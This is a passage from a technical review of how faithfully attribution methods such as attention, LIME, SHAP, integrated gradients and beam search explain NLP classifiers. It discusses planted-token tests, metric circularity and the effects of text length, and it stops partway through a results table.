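In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) labelled beer reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Because the labels were random, only these ordinary words could predict them. A recurrent network with attention learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy, yet the articles got 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. The average over eleven training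 runs was 10.3%. This is stronger evidence against attention than weak correlations with other methods, although it fits the earlier explanation that the network mixes information between words before weighting them.

Select-then-predict models did much better and selected almost only articles. But when half of each review contained decoy articles unrelated to the label, some models selected decoys and missed informative articles.

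Zhou and colleagues also warn that highlights cannot show when a classifier relies on a missing word. If only positive texts contain a planted token, for example, the classifier can predict "negative" because the token is absent. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar asymmetry for features inside a language model. It used 100 pairs of texts that differed by a small edit and measured how well attributions identified the features affected by the edit, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.79 when the edit inserted something and 0.52 when it removed something.

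Some tests with a known answer do not measure faithfulness. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) trained BERT to distinguish female, male and non-binary versions of the same sentences, which differ only in words such as "she", "he" and "they". Integrated gradients, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP put the most weight on these words, but none of them matched a baseline that measures how words vary with labels in the data and does not use the classifier. Because that baseline contains no information about what the classifier relied on, the benchmark shows whether a method finds the informative words, not whether it finds the words the classifier used. Wilming and colleagues therefore call their notion of correctness data-centric.

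### Joining sentences of different classes

We can also leave the sentences alone and control where they appear. TextFocus, from Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, joins sentences from different classes into a "mosaic". Half come from the class being explained, and the classifier must have labelled every sentence correctly on its own. Evidence for the class should then lie in its own sentences, and evidence against it in the others:

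TextFocus = (T⁺ + O⁻) / (T⁺ + T⁻ + O⁺ + O⁻)

Each sentence's scores are first divided by its length. T⁺ is then the sum of the positive scores in sentences of the target class, and T⁻ is the total size of the negative scores there. O⁺ and O⁻ are the same quantities for the other sentences. Suppose we join "a gorgeous, moving film" and "a dull mess" and explain the positive class. If, after division by length, the positive and negative scores total 0.40 and 0.05 in the first sentence and 0.10 and 0.25 in the second, TextFocus is (0.40 + 0.25) / 0.80, or about 0.81.

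The classifiers were versions of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Emotion is a set of tweets labelled with six emotions.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Four other gradient-based methods | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Random attributions would score 0.5. Integrated gradients averaged 0.51 on a network with random weights, which suggests that the high scores depend on what the classifier learned.

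The poor result for plain gradients needs cautious interpretation because Mariotti and colleagues used the mean, the setting that had failed on planted tokens. TextFocus could not have tested the gradient norm fairly either, because the norm has no negative scores. A sentiment classifier may be equally sensitive to "gorgeous" and "dull", so even a faithful norm could score about 0.5.

The test is also coarse, because highlighting "a" in the right sentence scores as well as highlighting "gorgeous". Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge that the known answer is not always correct, since a positive review can contain criticism. A high score therefore shows that a method can identify which sentences support a label, but not that it finds the right words in them.

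### What do methods highlight when no word matters?

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) reversed the planted-token test by giving the classifier nothing to learn. In one dataset, every text is a random sequence of 20 periods and commas with a random label. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent encoder, ten times each and recorded which token each method ranked first. Over many texts, an unbiased method should rank every position first equally often and favour neither symbol. The table shows how far the rankings were from this even spread, where 0 means no preference.

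| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Symbol, BERT | Symbol, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

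With ModernBERT, the plain gradient was strongly biased towards the start of the text. Integrated gradients had less position bias but tended to favour periods over commas. Across this dataset and two others with different tokens, position bias was usually weaker with ModernBERT, and bias towards particular tokens was usually weaker with BERT. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal these biases. On sequences of different punctuation marks, both were close to zero for every method, because removing tokens hardly affects a classifier that has learned nothing from them.

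Kamp and colleagues attribute these preferences at least partly to the methods, since different methods show different preferences for the same network. This is plausible but not conclusive. A classifier trained on random labels still gives slightly different probabilities for different texts, and these may happen to depend mostly on the first token. A faithful method would then favour the first position too, and methods that measure different things could still disagree.

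In a test on natural text, Kamp and colleagues joined three sentences, each containing a causal expression such as "because", in all six possible orders. Explanations of BERT gave slightly more weight to the last sentence, but this may be because BERT itself relied on it more.

A planted token that decides the label probably outweighs such preferences. But in an ordinary text, where weak evidence is spread over many words, these preferences could determine which word ranks first.

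### From planted tokens to irony and negation

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* considers planted shortcuts the most valid of the tests it reviews, but warns that a model may behave very differently on texts with and without a shortcut. A planted token means the same thing wherever it appears, but the effect of "good" in "not good" depends on the word before it, and no single word makes the ironic "just what we needed, another sequel" negative.

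Methods that succeed on simple cues may not succeed on harder ones. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives direct evidence of this from two tests. The first, a forerunner of TextFocus, joined ten sentences and checked whether the word ranked highest by the explanation came from a text of the predicted class. The best method overall on this test was a version of LIME that samples passages of up to six words. The second test used networks that predict whether the next verb is singular or plural, as in "the link provided by the editor above [encourages]". The explanation should point to the subject, "link", which may be far from the verb. The same version of LIME found the subject only 62 to 67% of the time, about as often as always choosing the last word before the verb would. Layer-wise relevance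 propagation found it 86 to 91% of the time.

Even in the planted tests, a little context can sharply reduce a method's precision. For the LSTM on IMDB, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 for a single token and 0.35 for a token in context.

Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. We have little reason to trust a method with irony if it misses a token that decides the label by itself. Finding the token shows only that the method can find that kind of shortcut in that kind of model. The tests also provide little evidence about optimisation-based methods, because the only one Bastings and colleagues included was LIME, a borderline case. They did not test beam search or learned masks.

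The limitation to simple cues matters less for someone looking for simple shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues recommend training models that are certain to use a known feature, and checking that the method highlights it, before explaining the real classifier. A moderation team worried about names of religious groups could plant a neutral name in its own training data, train a model with the same architecture and settings as the real classifier, and discard any method that fails to find the planted name.

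## Do optimisation-based explanations beat highlights on equal terms?

Optimisation-based methods usually get better comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores than highlights, as expected, since many of them choose words by those scores. A comparison on equal terms would allow every method the same number of classifier runs and use tests that no method had optimised. None of the comparisons below fully meets both conditions, but several come close to meeting one.

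### Results on the optimised metrics

Zhou and Shah's beam search looks for the ranking with the highest comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. They compared it with five other methods using a RoBERTa classifier and short sentences from film reviews.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 100 | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
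| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Beam search does best on both measures. Even with a width of 1, it beat LIME and took about a twelfth of the time. Still, LIME reaches 90% of the best difference without optimising for either property.

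Hase and colleagues compared local search with LIME and integrated gradients on BERT classifiers. The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points. Evidence Inference contains questions about the results of clinical trials. Random search tests random sets of words and keeps the best.

| Dataset | Local search | Random search | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 88.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 | 34.0 |
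| BoolQ | 72.8 | 55.8 | 52.0 | 16.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 56.3 | 42.8 | 47.6 | 26.5 |
| FEVER | 37.7 | 32.5 | 33.9 | 17.8 |
| MultiRC | 40.0 | 35.3 | 39.8 | 15.5 |

Local search also had the best sufficiency on all five datasets. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons (five datasets, each with an ordinary classifier and one trained on partial texts). Random search picks candidates without estimating which words matter, so its advantage must come from checking each candidate against the metric.

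However, optimising does not guarantee a good score. Hase and colleagues also tried a gradient-based search with the same budget, using a method related to the learned masks. On SNLI, its comprehensiveness was only 53.2, far below both LIME and random search.

This comparison favoured the searches because each had 1,000 runs for each of four rationale sizes, whereas LIME had 1,000 runs in total to produce one ranking for all four. When Hase and colleagues cut the searches to 250 runs per size, a search method did better in 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME in 8. LIME's wins all came on the four datasets with longer documents, and seven were for comprehensiveness. On FEVER, for example, LIME scored 33.9 and local search 25.8. Hase and colleagues suggest LIME for users who want high comprehensiveness at many rationale sizes but are limited to few runs.

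### Is the comparison circular?

A high score on an optimised metric shows that the search works, but not that the model relied on the chosen words. Zhou and Shah discuss this worry in terms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise it.

They reply that every metric defines its own best explanation. If comprehensiveness measures quality, the ranking that maximises it is the best explanation, and there is no reason to prefer LIME's. Anyone who rejects that ranking should also stop using comprehensiveness to decide between LIME and gradients. Every method also defines a metric on which it scores best. For instance, LIME scores best on a test that measures how close explanations are to LIME's.

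The first half of this argument is persuasive, but the second half weakens the case for beam search. If every method has some metric that favours it, a method's win on its own metric is only as meaningful as the independent reasons to trust that metric. There are such reasons to trust comprehensiveness, but it also partly measures how a classifier reacts to damaged text.

Zhou and Shah therefore ran tests that the search had not optimised.

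| Test | Beam search | LIME | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the top word changes the label (higher is better) | 25.0% | 25.5% | 26.4% |
| Share of words removed before the label changes (lower is better) | 25.2% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| Correlation between scores and single deletions (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

Occlusion is bound to win the tests based on single deletions. Between the other two methods, LIME is slightly ahead on those tests, and beam search is ahead on the share of words removed. That test deletes words from the top of the ranking, as comprehensiveness does, so it is the least independent of the three. (On a fourth test a random ranking scored best, and Zhou and Shah reject the test as flawed.)

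Planted words give a more independent check. Zhou and Shah gave film-review sentences random labels and edited each text to match its label. They added a single word, such as "terrible" or "excellent", or a whole sentence, such as "Not worth the money!", at the beginning or end. In a third version, they replaced "a", "an" and "the" with "a" for one label and "the" for the other. They made each type of edit either to texts with both labels or only to texts with the positive label. The table shows precision, which is the share of the k top-ranked words that were planted, where k is the number of planted words.

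| Edit | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Occlusion | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, both labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| One word, one label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Sentence, both labels | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Sentence, one label | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Swapped words, both labels | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Swapped words, one label | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

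Averaged over the six rows, beam search and LIME both score 0.79. The advantage that beam search had on its own metric has disappeared.

Beam search did best where the planted answer resembled its objective. If only positive texts contain an extra sentence, removing it leaves a text like those the classifier learned to label negative. The probability of the positive label then falls sharply, which the search detects. If each label has its own extra sentence, removing it leaves a text unlike either class, and the classifier's output is harder to predict.

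Zhou and Shah point out that a method cannot optimise its score on planted words because it has no access to the answer, just as a classifier under test has no access to the correct labels. However, researchers can only test for rules they know how to plant. On present evidence, beam search is better for finding the words with the largest measured effect on the output, but it seems no better than LIME for finding a simple shortcut.

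### Can a search exploit the classifier?

A classifier's output for a text fragment reflects both real evidence and an arbitrary response to unfamiliar input. A search that picks the highest-scoring of many fragments will therefore favour those where the arbitrary part happens to be large.

Suppose fragments without any real evidence have independent, normally distributed scores with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of the 28 word pairs in an eight-word review would then score about 0.70. The best of 1,000 fragments from a longer text would score about 0.82, as much as "gorgeous" scores on its own in the example review. The search could return a fragment like "start a but", which keeps the prediction positive even though the fragment did not contribute to the original prediction. LIME and SHAP are less vulnerable because they average a word's effect over many fragments.

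Zhou and Shah reasoned that if beam search depended on such flukes, small changes to its ranking should ruin its scores. They added random noise to each word's rank, with a standard deviation of up to four places, in sentences that averaged 19 words. Beam search's comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than that of other methods, but it was still the best at the highest noise level. They also compared each method's word scores with human ratings of how positive each word is, and beam search had the second-best agreement, after LIME. This comparison is weaker evidence because it assumes that the classifier relies on the words people consider positive or negative.

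The classifiers that Hase and colleagues trained on partial texts provide another check, because they react less arbitrarily to fragments. If local search had benefited from arbitrary reactions, its scores should worsen more than LIME's on these classifiers. On the four datasets with longer documents, comprehensiveness was 31 to 36% lower for local search and 28 to 35% lower for LIME, so arbitrary reactions explain little of local search's lead there. On SNLI, however, sufficiency worsened more than twice as much for local search as for LIME, which suggests that odd fragments had helped the search considerably. The check is incomplete because training used random fragments, and a search may find unusual ones that the new classifiers also handle badly.

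A rationale can also mislead without any fluke, because the model may have used parts of the input that can be removed without changing its answer. Hase and colleagues discuss an objection from De Cao and colleagues, who consider a model that decides whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s by counting both. For the sequence 8, 1, 8, 8, 1, a search for the smallest sufficient set returns a single 8, although the model counted all five digits. De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias.

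Hase and colleagues reply that the objective is at fault, not the search, and that anyone who wants the digits the model used should define "used" and search for digits that fit the definition. They are right, but they don't offer a definition, and comprehensiveness would not supply one. Removing two of the 8s reverses the answer, whereas removing the 1s only strengthens it, so the most comprehensive rationale also leaves out digits that the model counted.

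### Learned masks and trained explainers

Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC, which learns a mask for each text, on long film reviews, using BERT as the classifier. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores are averages over 19 rationale sizes. The last column shows agreement with the passages people marked.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement on passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.518 | 0.028 | 0.163 |
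| Shapley value sampling | 0.728 | −0.015 | 0.079 |
| Integrated gradients, summed | 0.528 | 0.048 | 0.071 |
| LIME | 0.496 | 0.047 | 0.076 |
| Occlusion | 0.415 | 0.022 | 0.125 |

MaRC is clearly best only on agreement with people, which measures plausibility. Shapley value sampling, which adds words in random orders and averages the effect of each, is well ahead on both faithfulness measures. Integrated gradients is slightly ahead of MaRC on comprehensiveness, and occlusion is slightly ahead of it on sufficiency.

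Brinner and Zarrieß are not surprised that Shapley sampling does well, because it resembles the tests. But MaRC resembles them too, since its objective explicitly rewards both properties and it hides words with the same padding token. MaRC may score lower partly because it learns a single mask, so its objective does little to make it rank the visible words correctly among themselves. The tests depend on that ranking at all 19 sizes.

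Barkan and colleagues report much stronger results for their trained explainer. When fine-tuned on each text, it had the best comprehensiveness in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The models included Llama 2 and Mistral. The table shows comprehensiveness for four of these combinations, with the top 20% of tokens removed. DecompX, a relevance-decomposition method, breaks the network's token vectors into parts and passes them through the model layer by layer.

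| Method | SST-2, RoBERTa | SST-2, BERT | IMDB, RoBERTa | IMDB, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer, fine-tuned | 0.576 | 0.467 | 0.787 | 0.808 |
| Trained explainer, one pass | 0.235 | 0.240 | 0.518 | 0.611 |
| DecompX | 0.393 | 0.467 | 0.544 | 0.706 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.360 | 0.334 | 0.438 | 0.335 |
| LIME | 0.356 | 0.273 | 0.044 | 0.069 |
| Beam search | 0.137 | 0.517 | too slow | too slow |

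These wins are on a metric that the fine-tuned explainer optimises directly, since it keeps whichever mask scores best on the text being explained. Without fine-tuning, the explainer is no better overall than integrated gradients. Each had the higher comprehensiveness in six of the twelve combinations of three encoders and four datasets. DecompX matches the fine-tuned explainer for BERT on SST-2 and takes 0.14 seconds per text instead of 1.5. But it fails on DistilBERT, scoring 0.089 on SST-2 compared with 0.638 for the fine-tuned explainer.

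Beam search scored well below LIME on comprehensiveness with RoBERTa, although Zhou and Shah had found the opposite for a RoBERTa classifier on similar sentences. Because beam search looks for explanations with high comprehensiveness, its low score most likely reflects a mismatch between what the search optimised and what the test measured, perhaps in how words correspond to RoBERTa's tokens. LIME's scores on IMDB also look suspiciously low, given that Brinner and Zarrieß found it nearly as comprehensive as MaRC on long film reviews. The size of a method's lead therefore depends a good deal on how carefully researchers set up the competing methods.

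DeepFaith, from Guo and colleagues, had the best average rank of nine methods over ten faithfulness metrics on IMDB, but tied for first on AG News.

| Method | IMDB, recurrent | IMDB, transformer | AG News, recurrent | AG News, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Occlusion | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Gradient-based SHAP | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
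| LIME, ten copies | 7.7 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

DeepFaith's training explanations had to pass a filter based on the same ten metrics used to evaluate it, so none of the metrics is an unseen test. The metrics also aren't ten separate pieces of evidence. For the recurrent network on IMDB, the AOPC and the deletion score add up to about 0.96 for every method, so one is the other reversed. A third metric is almost identical to the AOPC, so a good result on deletion is counted three times.

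DeepFaith's individual scores are less favourable than its ranks. For the recurrent network on AG News, its AOPC was 0.648, compared with 0.727 for occlusion and 0.787 for gradient-based SHAP. LIME reached 0.657 with only ten altered copies. On IMDB, DeepFaith had the second-lowest score of the nine methods on a metric that correlates summed word scores with the effects of removing random sets of words, although it is trained to maximise this kind of correlation.

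### Choosing an attention map for each text

Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, combine the two families. Their method, Optimus, leaves the attention weights unchanged and searches for the best way to read them. It can average the heads, multiply them or pick one, and it can do the same with the layers. It then takes the summary token's row or column from the resulting table, or the maximum or mean of each column. For the smaller BERT, with twelve layers and twelve heads, this gives (2 + 12) × (2 + 12) × 4 = 784 possible maps.

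Optimus scores each map with

(1/L) × Σ_i v_i / r_i

where L is the number of tokens and r_i is the token's rank by the size of its score. If the map gives token i a positive score, v_i is the fall in probability when that token alone is removed. If the score is negative, v_i is the rise. A score of zero counts against the map whenever removing the token has any effect.

Removing "gorgeous" from the example review lowers the probability by 0.04. A map that ranks the word first with a positive score gets 0.04 for it before the division by L, and one that ranks it fifth gets 0.008. Removing "slow" raises the probability, so a positive score on "slow" lowers the map's total. Ordinary attention weights are never negative, so Mylonas and colleagues also try the pre-softmax values.

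In tests on seven datasets, including sentiment, hate speech and biomedical texts, the attention maps chosen by Optimus reportedly competed with leading methods and sometimes beat them. However, the circularity problem is especially clear here, because Optimus scores its maps using the same deletions that occlusion uses. Occlusion ranks tokens by the size of the effect of deleting them and gives each the right sign, so it gets the highest possible score on Optimus's metric. No attention map can beat it on that metric, and occlusion requires the same number of runs.

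Attention might still capture evidence that single deletions miss, such as redundant evidence, but showing this would require a different test. Mylonas and colleagues report that their metric correlates strongly with agreement with human rationales, but that agreement measures plausibility, not faithfulness. A variant that takes less compute seems more useful in practice. It chooses the best way to read attention on a sample of texts and then reuses it, so each later explanation needs only one run.

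### How many runs does each method need?

The table gives the approximate number of runs needed for one explanation. A backward pass, which computes gradients, counts as a run. Beam search of width B on a text of L words takes about B × L × (L + 1) runs, because each new candidate needs one run with only the chosen words and one without them.

| Method | 20-word sentence | 230-word review |
|---|---|---|
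| Attention | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Occlusion, or Optimus for each text | 21 | 231 |
| Integrated gradients, as Hase and colleagues ran them | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| LIME, default for text | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Local search, four sizes, one measure | up to 4,000 | 4,000 |
| MaRC | hundreds | hundreds |
| Beam search, width 10 | 4,200 | 530,000 |

Trained explainers need only one pass through the explainer, after the initial cost of training.

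Methods can take different amounts of time for the same number of runs. When Hase and colleagues gave each method about 1,000 runs on long documents, integrated gradients took about 79 seconds per text, more than twice as long as local search and over four times as long as LIME. Local search can test ten candidates at once, which reduces the time taken but not the number of runs.

Compute is no reason to avoid a search on single sentences. Beam search of width 1 needs about 420 runs for 20 words, fewer than LIME's default, and even at that width it outscored LIME on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For a 230-word review, the same search needs about 53,000 runs, more than ten times as many as LIME.

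## How do the results depend on input length?

Besides changing how much computation an explanation needs, moving from single sentences to whole reviews gives the explanation method more words to choose from and tends to introduce repeated evidence. A test that keeps a fixed share of the words also has to remove far more of them from a long text. These effects can push scores in opposite directions, so a change in a method's score on longer texts may not reflect a change in its faithfulness.

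### Short and long film reviews

SST-2 and IMDB make a natural comparison because both contain film reviews. Basu and Chakraborty explained BERT's predictions for 500 texts from each. They kept the top fifth of the tokens and measured sufficiency as the share of the prediction that these tokens preserved, so higher is better here. The last two columns average over rationale sizes.

| Method | SST-2, top fifth | IMDB, top fifth | SST-2, all sizes | IMDB, all sizes |
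|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.617 | 0.182 | 0.302 | 0.284 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.492 | 0.149 | 0.256 | 0.326 |
| Attention | 0.398 | 0.385 | 0.250 | 0.346 |
| Gradient | 0.394 | 0.519 | 0.253 | 0.345 |

LIME was the best method on SST-2, and the plain gradient was the worst. On IMDB the gradient was best, and LIME's rationale kept only 18% of the prediction. The gradient's rationale was significantly better than random words for 57% of IMDB reviews and attention's for 33%, but those of LIME and integrated gradients never were. LIME may have used too few altered copies for such long texts, but that can't be the whole explanation, because integrated gradients don't rely on random copies and also fell steeply.

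The reversal depends heavily on the cut-off. On IMDB, the best and worst methods are 0.37 apart at a cut-off of a fifth of the tokens, but only 0.06 apart when averaged over rationale sizes.

The contrast looks different for generative models. The table shows the win rate, which is the percentage of cases where words chosen by attention beat randomly chosen words, when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other words or replaced them with words from other texts.

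| Model | SST-2, deletion | SST-2, replacement | IMDB, deletion | IMDB, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 | 52.4 | 44.0 | 38.3 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 | 45.5 | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 | 52.7 | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 | 59.6 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
| Mistral | 57.5 | 56.1 | 83.8 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 80.5 |
| Average | 57.2 | 53.1 | 68.8 | 74.5 |

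For most models, attention did better on the long IMDB reviews than on the shorter SST-2 sentences. Gradients also improved, from an average of 47% to 65% under deletion, and attention's lead over them shrank from ten points to about four.

Part of this rise may come simply from selecting more words. Suppose each word adds an independent amount to the score, with a standard deviation of 1, and a method picks words that are on average 0.5 better than random ones. With four words, the method leads a random set by 2 on average, and the totals of random sets have a standard deviation of 2, so the method wins about 84% of the time. With forty words, it leads by 20 and the standard deviation is about 6.3, so it wins more than 99.9% of the time, even though it is no better at picking words. Win rates are therefore best compared between texts of similar length.

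The two datasets also differ in more than length. IMDB reviewers have room to describe the plot and weigh good points against bad, whereas an SST-2 sentence often contains just a verdict. Basu and Chakraborty cut every text off at 512 tokens, so the models did not receive the end of the longest reviews. An explanation that keeps a fifth of the words has about four words for a 20-word sentence but 46 for a 230-word review, so the two explanations are very different in kind. Some of the models also barely worked as classifiers. With its standard prompt, GPT-2 labelled 52% of SST-2 texts and 42% of IMDB texts correctly, when guessing would get about half right. An explanation can be faithful to a bad classifier, but results from such a model are weak evidence of how explanations behave when the classifier has learned the task.

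### More words to choose from

Every attribution contains some error, and errors matter more when there are more words to rank. The largest of 20 random, normally distributed scores is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, rising to 2.7 for 200 scores and 3.9 for 10,000. A word whose true score is 2.5 standard deviations above the noise would usually rank first in a sentence, but in a long review some irrelevant word would often outrank it.

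Longer inputs also cause a problem for attention, because its weights sum to 1 and that total is spread over more tokens. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) reports that as prompts get longer, language models' attention to the relevant text falls sharply, along with their accuracy.

LIME needs more altered copies of a text as the text gets longer, because it estimates one coefficient per distinct word. If no word repeats, 1,000 copies give 50 per coefficient for a 20-word sentence, but only one for every six coefficients for a 6,000-word contract. With fewer copies than words, many sets of coefficients can fit the results equally well. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Focus-LIME*, call this "attribution dilution". They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 yes/no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. With 1,000 copies, LIME's AOPC was 0 for both models and both kinds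 of document, so removing up to 100 of its top-ranked words made no measurable difference.

Their remedy is to narrow the search before using the expensive model:

1. Divide the document into paragraphs and score them with LIME on a smaller, cheaper model.
2. Keep the best paragraphs, divide them into sentences and score those in the same way.
3. Continue until only a small part of the text is left.
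4. Run LIME on the original model, deleting words only from that part and leaving everything else in place.

On contracts, narrowing the text with the cheap model raised the AOPC from 0 to 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.52 for DeepSeek V3. Using the large model for the narrowing gave almost the same scores, so the cheap model seems adequate. The zeros are slightly less bad than they look, because 100 words are under 2% of a 6,000-word contract, and deleting them will rarely affect the model's output unless they include the clause that answers the question.

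Narrowing the text also helped, but much less, on IMDB reviews, which averaged 228 words. It raised AOPC by 11% on average, and by 32% when only the top ten words were deleted. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues narrowed the text step by step and reported the stage that gave the best explanation, which may have scored well partly by chance.

SHAP has the same sampling problem. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) explained the same BERT predictions several times with different random seeds and compared the rankings. The table gives the average rank correlation between two runs of KernelSHAP, the regression version of SHAP. Yelp contains restaurant reviews, and MNLI contains sentence pairs for natural language inference.

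| Altered copies per text | Yelp | MNLI | Seconds per Yelp review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 33 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 123 |

With 200 copies of a Yelp review, two runs shared only about one of their top five words on average. Shapley value sampling did much better with 25 random word orders, reaching 0.84 on Yelp. But each order needs about one classifier call per word, so 25 orders of a 200-word review need about 5,000 calls. The average explanation took three minutes.

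Yang and colleagues also sorted the texts by length within each dataset. Agreement between runs tended to fall as texts got longer and had already dropped considerably at 20 tokens. They suggest that a good estimate needs samples containing each phrase that affects the label, and the number of possible phrases grows quickly with length.

This comparison keeps the task and the classifier the same, so it is better evidence about length than the contrast between SST-2 and IMDB. But it measures stability, not faithfulness. If two runs give conflicting rankings, at least one must be wrong, but agreement doesn't show that either is right. Yang and colleagues also trained a network to predict Shapley values directly. Because this network draws no samples, it gives the same ranking every time, and would do so even if it had been trained badly.

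### Repeated evidence

In the example review, "gorgeous" was enough for the prediction but not needed for it, because "moving" also supported the positive label. As reviews get longer and more words express the same opinion, short rationales should score worse on comprehensiveness but not on sufficiency.

Repetition also makes the evidence harder to find. "Gorgeous" and "moving" each had a Shapley value of 0.25, but if ten such words shared the same total of 0.50, each would get only 0.05. A sampling error too small to matter in a sentence could then move one of these words well down the ranking. Liu and colleagues' narrowing is also risky here, because deleting praise from the chosen part of the review doesn't change the classifier's output if the same praise appears in a part that LIME leaves in place.

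The effect of adding text depends on whether it adds evidence. *LongGuard* (2026) found that safety classifiers' attention to an unsafe passage fell as the amount of harmless text around it grew, but not when the extra text repeated the passage.

Zhao and Aletras noticed another kind of repetition in Evidence Inference, whose abstracts of clinical trials average 363 words. For one abstract they used DeepLift, which compares the network's activations with those for a blank input. The top 20% of words in DeepLift's ranking included several copies of the drug name "aliskiren" and many copies of "from" and "in". These words had a rescaled comprehensiveness of 0.81, but a random 20% scored 0.85. Zhao and Aletras suspect that the random words did well because they were more varied. That could explain a good sufficiency score, since a second copy of a word adds little to the first. It explains a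 good comprehensiveness score less convincingly, since that requires removing every copy of a word. A simpler explanation is that removing any 70 or so words damages an abstract enough to change the prediction.

### Heavier damage

Removal tests usually delete a share of the text, so the number of missing words grows with length. Keeping a fifth of a 230-word review means deleting 184 words, whereas replacement keeps the review at its natural length. Basu and Chakraborty think the larger number of missing words explains why deletion and replacement compare differently on their two film datasets. Deletion gave attention a higher win rate than replacement did for six of seven models on SST-2, but a lower one for four of seven on IMDB, by more than 20 points for both Llama models.

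This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the random baselines should largely cancel out damage that all fragments share. GPT-2, LFM2 and DeepSeek also did slightly better under deletion on IMDB, as most models did on SST-2.

Zhao and Aletras's soft measures, which hide part of each word's embedding instead of removing whole words, provide another clue. The table shows how often each measure rated a real explanation above random scores.

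| Dataset | Average words | Comprehensiveness | Soft version | Sufficiency | Soft version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 18 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| MultiRC | 305 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Evidence Inference | 363 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

For sufficiency, the soft version gained more than 0.2 on both long datasets and 0.08 on SST, but lost on AG News. We would expect this if keeping only a few words did more damage to long texts. There is no such pattern for comprehensiveness. The evidence is weak because the long datasets also involve a different task, answering questions about a passage, and Zhao and Aletras used different classifiers for them (RoBERTa for MultiRC and a version of BERT trained on scientific text for Evidence Inference).

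### Finding a hidden message

Zhang and colleagues controlled length more directly, by hiding a sentence containing a password in irrelevant text. They asked a language model for the password and checked that it answered correctly. An attribution of the answer should then assign its score to the hidden sentence, the question and the general instructions at the start. These total about 75 tokens, however much irrelevant text surrounds them.

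The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-7B with prompts of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. The middle columns give the percentage of the total score that fell on relevant text. The last two columns divide this percentage by what it would be if the scores were uniform.

| Method | Share, 1,000 | Share, 4,000 | Ratio to uniform, 1,000 | Ratio to uniform, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform scores | 7.50 | 1.88 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
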